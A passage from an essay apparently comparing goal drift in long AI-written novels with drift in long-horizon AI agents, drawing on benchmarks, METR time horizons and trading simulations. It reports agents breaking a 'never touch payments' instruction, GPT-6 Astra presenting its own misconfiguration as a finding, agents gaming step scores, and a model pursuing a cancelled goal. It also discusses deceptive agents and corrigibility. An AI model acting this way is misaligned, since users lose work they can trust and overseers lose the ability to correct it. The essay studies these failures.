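The correlation doesn't establish this, because the effect of uncertainty depends on where in the story it occurs. When a mystery first names the colonel's widow, hundreds of names would do, so high entropy is harmless. When she returns in chapter thirty, only the name she was given will do, so entropy should be low.

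Uncertainty about words also differs from variety among stories. The entropy of a whole story is the sum of the average entropies at each token:

*H*(story) = Σ *H*(*wₜ* | *w₁*, …, *wₜ₋₁*).

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and reports that instruction tuning and reward-based training affect them differently. For example, a model that picks one of eight plots at random in its first sentence and has no freedom afterwards can tell eight different stories, even though its three bits of entropy are all in the opening. Another model might vary its synonyms in every sentence but always tell the same story.

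Post-trained models seem to lean towards losing variety between plots while keeping plenty of freedom in phrasing, which does little for consistency. In the Olmo 3 study, the Think model's stories became much more alike in meaning, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Other kinds of variety within a story may do no harm either. The writing system StoryWriter told events out of order with almost no loss of relevance to the premise. A story can also move from a quiet scene to a violent quarrel without contradicting itself. Sharp turns might still make errors more likely, since each adds facts that later text must not contradict. But Li and colleagues didn't count contradictions in their continuations, and the *New Yorker* stories they used were all under 5,000 words.

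An experiment could separate these possibilities by having the same model write many novels from one outline. It would sharpen the model's probabilities throughout some novels, only where the text returns to an established fact in others, and not at all in the rest. If sharpening only at established facts prevented as many contradictions as sharpening throughout, a long story could stay consistent without becoming more predictable. Sharpening selectively would require a record of the facts already established, much like the explicit story state that some writing systems keep.

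## How far findings about stories hold for agents with long tasks

A record of established facts could help an agent as well as a novelist, provided that a long task is enough like a long story. The case for applying research on stories to agents rests on three premises:

1. A long story with a required ending and a long task both demand that each step respect a growing set of facts and obligations.
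2. The causes of drift found in stories also operate in agents.
3. Nothing in an agent's situation cancels those causes.

If all three are true, whatever keeps a story on course should help an agent too.

### A coding task as a plot

Suppose a user asks a programming agent to let an online shop's customers log in with a code sent by email. Existing passwords must keep working, and the agent must never change the database tables that hold payments. The vocabulary of narrative planning fits this job quite well:

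| Term | In the mystery | In the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Author goal | the doctor turns out to be the murderer | customers can log in with a code or a password |
| Subgoal | the detective finds the key | the shop can store each code and its expiry time |
| Causal link | the doctor has no alibi, which the murder requires | an early step adds an expiry column, which the login check needs |
| Causal threat | a scene that gives the doctor an alibi | a clean-up step that deletes the column because nothing uses it yet |
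| Open promise | explain the stopped clock | remove the shortcut that skips the login during testing |
| Invariant | the detective doesn't suspect the doctor until the last chapter | the payments tables stay unchanged |

Forgetting the shortcut would be like abandoning a plot element, but with worse consequences, because anyone could then enter any customer's account. Ma and colleagues make the same comparison starting from stories, arguing that narrating an interactive story is primarily a problem of satisfying constraints over a long run and only secondarily a creative writing task.

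Stories and agent tasks are less alike in where their facts come from. A novelist who writes that a bridge is mined makes it true in the story, but an agent that writes that a database has an expiry column may be wrong, or a colleague may have since renamed the column. The agent also inherits most of its obligations. Other pages of an online shop may rely on the login function in ways the user never mentioned, and a list of the agent's own promises would omit those dependencies.

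An agent can check the current state directly, because its files and database hold an exact record of it. When a model writes a story, the state has to be extracted from the prose.

A mystery also has to conceal its ending, so the chapters before the reveal do little to help a model keep to it. The programming agent doesn't have to conceal its goal, and once it has written half of the email login, that code makes the other half a likely continuation. A planner that leaves out every event that doesn't serve the ending can produce a thin story, but the shop's owner wants the agent to leave out work that doesn't serve the goal.

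An agent can't revise its actions as freely as a writer can revise a draft. It can restore an old version of a file, but it can't take back a code it has emailed to ten thousand customers.

The first premise therefore holds for how steps depend on one another. But the agent won't necessarily have as much trouble as a novelist finding out what is true.

### Where long runs break

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages to see when agents start to fail. They measure a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Buying headphones on a website might take eight, and the task's length is still eight if an agent takes 50.

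They lengthened some tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, and others by joining several tasks together. A joined task made of *s* smaller ones needs

*H* = *H₁* + *H₂* + … + *Hₛ* + ε

actions, where ε covers the work of switching between tasks and checking that one hasn't spoiled another. A robot that has stacked some cubes, for instance, may need to check that they are still standing before it moves on to the spheres.

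The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Their main results are for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind the best models of late 2026. As tasks were extended, success rates typically held steady or fell slowly at first, then collapsed. The collapse came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on database and operating-system tasks.

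If errors were independent and each added part succeeded 80 per cent of the time, tasks with one to four parts would succeed 80, 64, 51 and 41 per cent of the time, with the biggest drop at the start. A plateau followed by a collapse suggests instead that problems build up during a run. However, one extension can add more actions than another, or harder ones, so the collapse may partly reflect a jump in the amount or difficulty of the work.

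A model judge then sorted the failures into seven types, some of which closely resemble failures in long stories. In one example, a user says never to touch the payments part of a database. Much later, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables, although the instruction is still in its context window. In another, an early table mistakenly includes deleted records, and every later analysis that uses the table has the same error.

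Agents do forget constraints in this way, but such failures, together with those caused by memory limits and false assumptions, made up only 27.5 per cent of failures in these tests. The rest involved bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated mistakes. Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory failures become the main kinds of failure as tasks get longer. Their main breakdown gives this conclusion little support because it groups failures by type of task, not by length.

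The judge's labels agreed well with one human annotator's on 40 failed runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61). Judging from transcripts can establish only that an agent broke a rule, not whether the rule had lost its share of attention or the agent was imitating its own earlier steps. The trading simulations are better evidence on that point, because the researchers changed the agents' histories directly and many agents continued the drift in those histories.

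In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues say the causes are so hard to separate partly because a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as a task grows. An agent that stops halfway and one that spends 200 steps on the wrong subgoal both get the same failing result. Researchers have responded by scoring individual steps, both to train agents and to test them. Chen and colleagues warn that if the training and test scores rest on the same idea of progress, they will share its mistakes. An agent could then learn to take steps that only look like progress and still score well on the test.

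At least some of the causes of drift in stories evidently also affect agents, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes to agents' failures.

### What tests and training change

The strongest evidence against applying the findings about stories to agents is that agents now complete some very long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

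If the chance *h* of a fatal mistake were the same for every hour's worth of work, a 27-hour horizon would mean that

(1 − *h*)²⁷ = 0.5,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.025. All causes of failure together, including goal drift, would then ruin only about one run in 40 per hour of human work. Agents that routinely lost their goal could not do this well.

The number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. But the rate of improvement changed by less than ten per cent in every version of the analysis.

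The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much greater achievement than extending it from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Neither human time nor difficulty measures how much text an agent produces, so a 27-hour horizon can't be converted into a number of chapters.

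Feedback probably explains much of the agents' success, because it counters several causes of drift at once. If the clean-up step deletes the expiry column, the login test fails the next time the agent runs it, whereas a model writing a story gets no error message when it gives the doctor an alibi. The agent didn't write the error message, so the message interrupts the pattern of the agent's earlier output. It is also the latest text in the context window, and it restates part of the goal just when the agent has departed from it.

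Asking a model to check its own chapter is a poor substitute for an outside check. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside information.

Training also matters. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. When the reward depends on the finished task, training does less to reinforce responses that please whoever wrote the latest message.

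The third premise is therefore false for a good deal of programming. But tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to check for. An agent could alter the payments tables and still pass every login test, with no effect on its benchmark score. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the successes claimed on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, reflect weak tests or answers that leaked into the training data. The 27-hour figure is good evidence that agents can hold on to the part of a goal that a check covers, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the goal.

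### Work that no program can mark

Findings about stories may still be instructive for the many jobs that have no test suite. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a research question is worth asking or whether a chart makes its point. The reinforcement learning that has improved coding agents is also harder to apply to such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose answers are harder to verify.

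METR's update had similar results. According to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations for AI systems in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. They did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

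A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

These results show that agents are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically, but not that they drift from their goal there. When Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, it was still making the graphic that Epoch had asked for. Most of the faults that Hong and colleagues describe also resemble dull writing in a story more than a departure from its planned ending.

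One of their examples does look like a lost connection between a step and its purpose. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent hadn't forgotten the experiment, but it treated the effects of a bad setting as evidence. A planner would have recorded that the budget was there to let the models show their abilities.

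Figures on OpenAI's agents suggest that real work is harder than benchmarks, even when the work is programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of coding agents in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Code can normally be tested, so having a way to check the work can't be the only thing that determines whether agents succeed.

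*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80 per cent horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work with horizons that Naam extrapolated from scores on a general index of AI capability. The two differ by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The extrapolated horizons aren't direct measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone. Real tasks resemble the middle of a long novel in that they come with unstated obligations and half-relevant history, which benchmark tasks mostly lack.

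### Which suggestions survive

Research on stories can't tell anyone how often an agent will lose its goal. It can still suggest what to try, especially for the parts of a goal that no test covers. Some of these suggestions have already had a trial on agents:

| Suggestion | Has anyone tested it on agents? |
|---|---|
| Say exactly what the goal covers | Yes. It cured GPT-5-mini's drift in the trading simulation, though most other models improved little |
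| Explain what the whole task is for | Yes. It made an agent much less likely to email people outside the permitted group |
| Keep the full wording of a condition when handing work over | Yes. Restoring it to damaged handover notes eliminated forbidden actions |
| Check for authorisation before acting | Yes. With the same damaged notes, this instruction worked almost as well |
| Let a new agent start from the files, without its predecessor's transcript | Yes, with mixed results. It helped strong models take over from weak ones and hurt weak ones taking over from strong ones |
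| Keep a running list of unfulfilled obligations | Only indirectly. NSTAGENT's story state, which includes such a list, reduced contradictions in novels |
| Record the purpose of every step | Apparently not. Narrative planners do this, but they work with exact descriptions of each action |

The two suggestions that come most directly from narrative planning have the least evidence from agents. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents verify and repair their plans during a run and have a memory that brings old constraints back into view, but they didn't test either idea.

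In the login task, a record of obligations might have three entries: to keep the expiry column because the login check reads it, to remove the testing shortcut before finishing the job, and to stay out of the payments tables throughout, as the user instructed. Before deleting the column, the agent would consult the record and see that the login check depends on it. That seems likely to help, but the agent writes the record itself, and a wrong entry could mislead it for the rest of the run, as the wrong name for a bishop did in one of NSTAGENT's novels.

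Software can enforce some of the entries for an agent, an option novelists don't have. The user can add a test that fails as long as the shortcut exists. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's requests, can block the agent from writing to the payments tables. The condition then holds even if the agent stops attending to it, much as a planner rejects a step that breaks a causal link. Written reminders are most useful for obligations that can't be made into a test or a permission, such as keeping the error messages polite.

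### When a steady goal is a bad one

Most of this advice would make agents stick to their goals more consistently, which is an improvement only if the goal is worth pursuing. The user may want something harmful or may have described a reasonable wish badly. An agent can also mistake a temporary goal for its real one, and sticking to it would then prolong the mistake.

Menon and colleagues, who ran the trading simulations with newer models, point out that drift currently limits some risks. An agent that set out to deceive its users would have to keep to that aim through a long run full of other text, and current agents are not very good at keeping to any aim for that long. Curing drift would remove that limit. They add that steadier agents may lack corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct or stop them.

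But drift is a poor safeguard. The weakness that might make a deceptive agent lose its goal also lets outsiders steer an honest one toward a goal they choose.

The simulations suggest that an agent can be both steady and correctable. GPT-5.1 was among the steadiest models, yet it switched goals as soon as the researchers rewrote its system prompt. Qwen3-235B readily inherited drift but kept pursuing the cancelled goal. Models in the rewriting test rarely compromised between the old goal and the new one, so an agent that missed the change pursued the old goal almost perfectly.

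This evidence is encouraging but limited, because both goals came from a prompt and GPT-5.1 had no evident tendency to pursue either without being told to. A goal learned in training might be much harder to change.

The remedies also differ in how they affect a bad goal. Repeating an instruction, or calling it the agent's only goal, strengthens it whether or not it still makes sense. Recording the reason for the instruction gives the agent grounds to stop. Suppose the shop wants its login page to use emailed codes because customers forget their passwords, and the agent discovers that most accounts have no email address. An agent with only the instruction would finish the page, but one that also had the reason could see that the page won't solve the problem and ask the user what to do. Since only the user may revise the goal, a record of obligations should also include who may change each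 entry.

Recording reasons does not protect against a user whose reasons are bad. Someone who means to rob the shop's customers can give the agent a clear purpose for every step, so safety then depends on the agent refusing.
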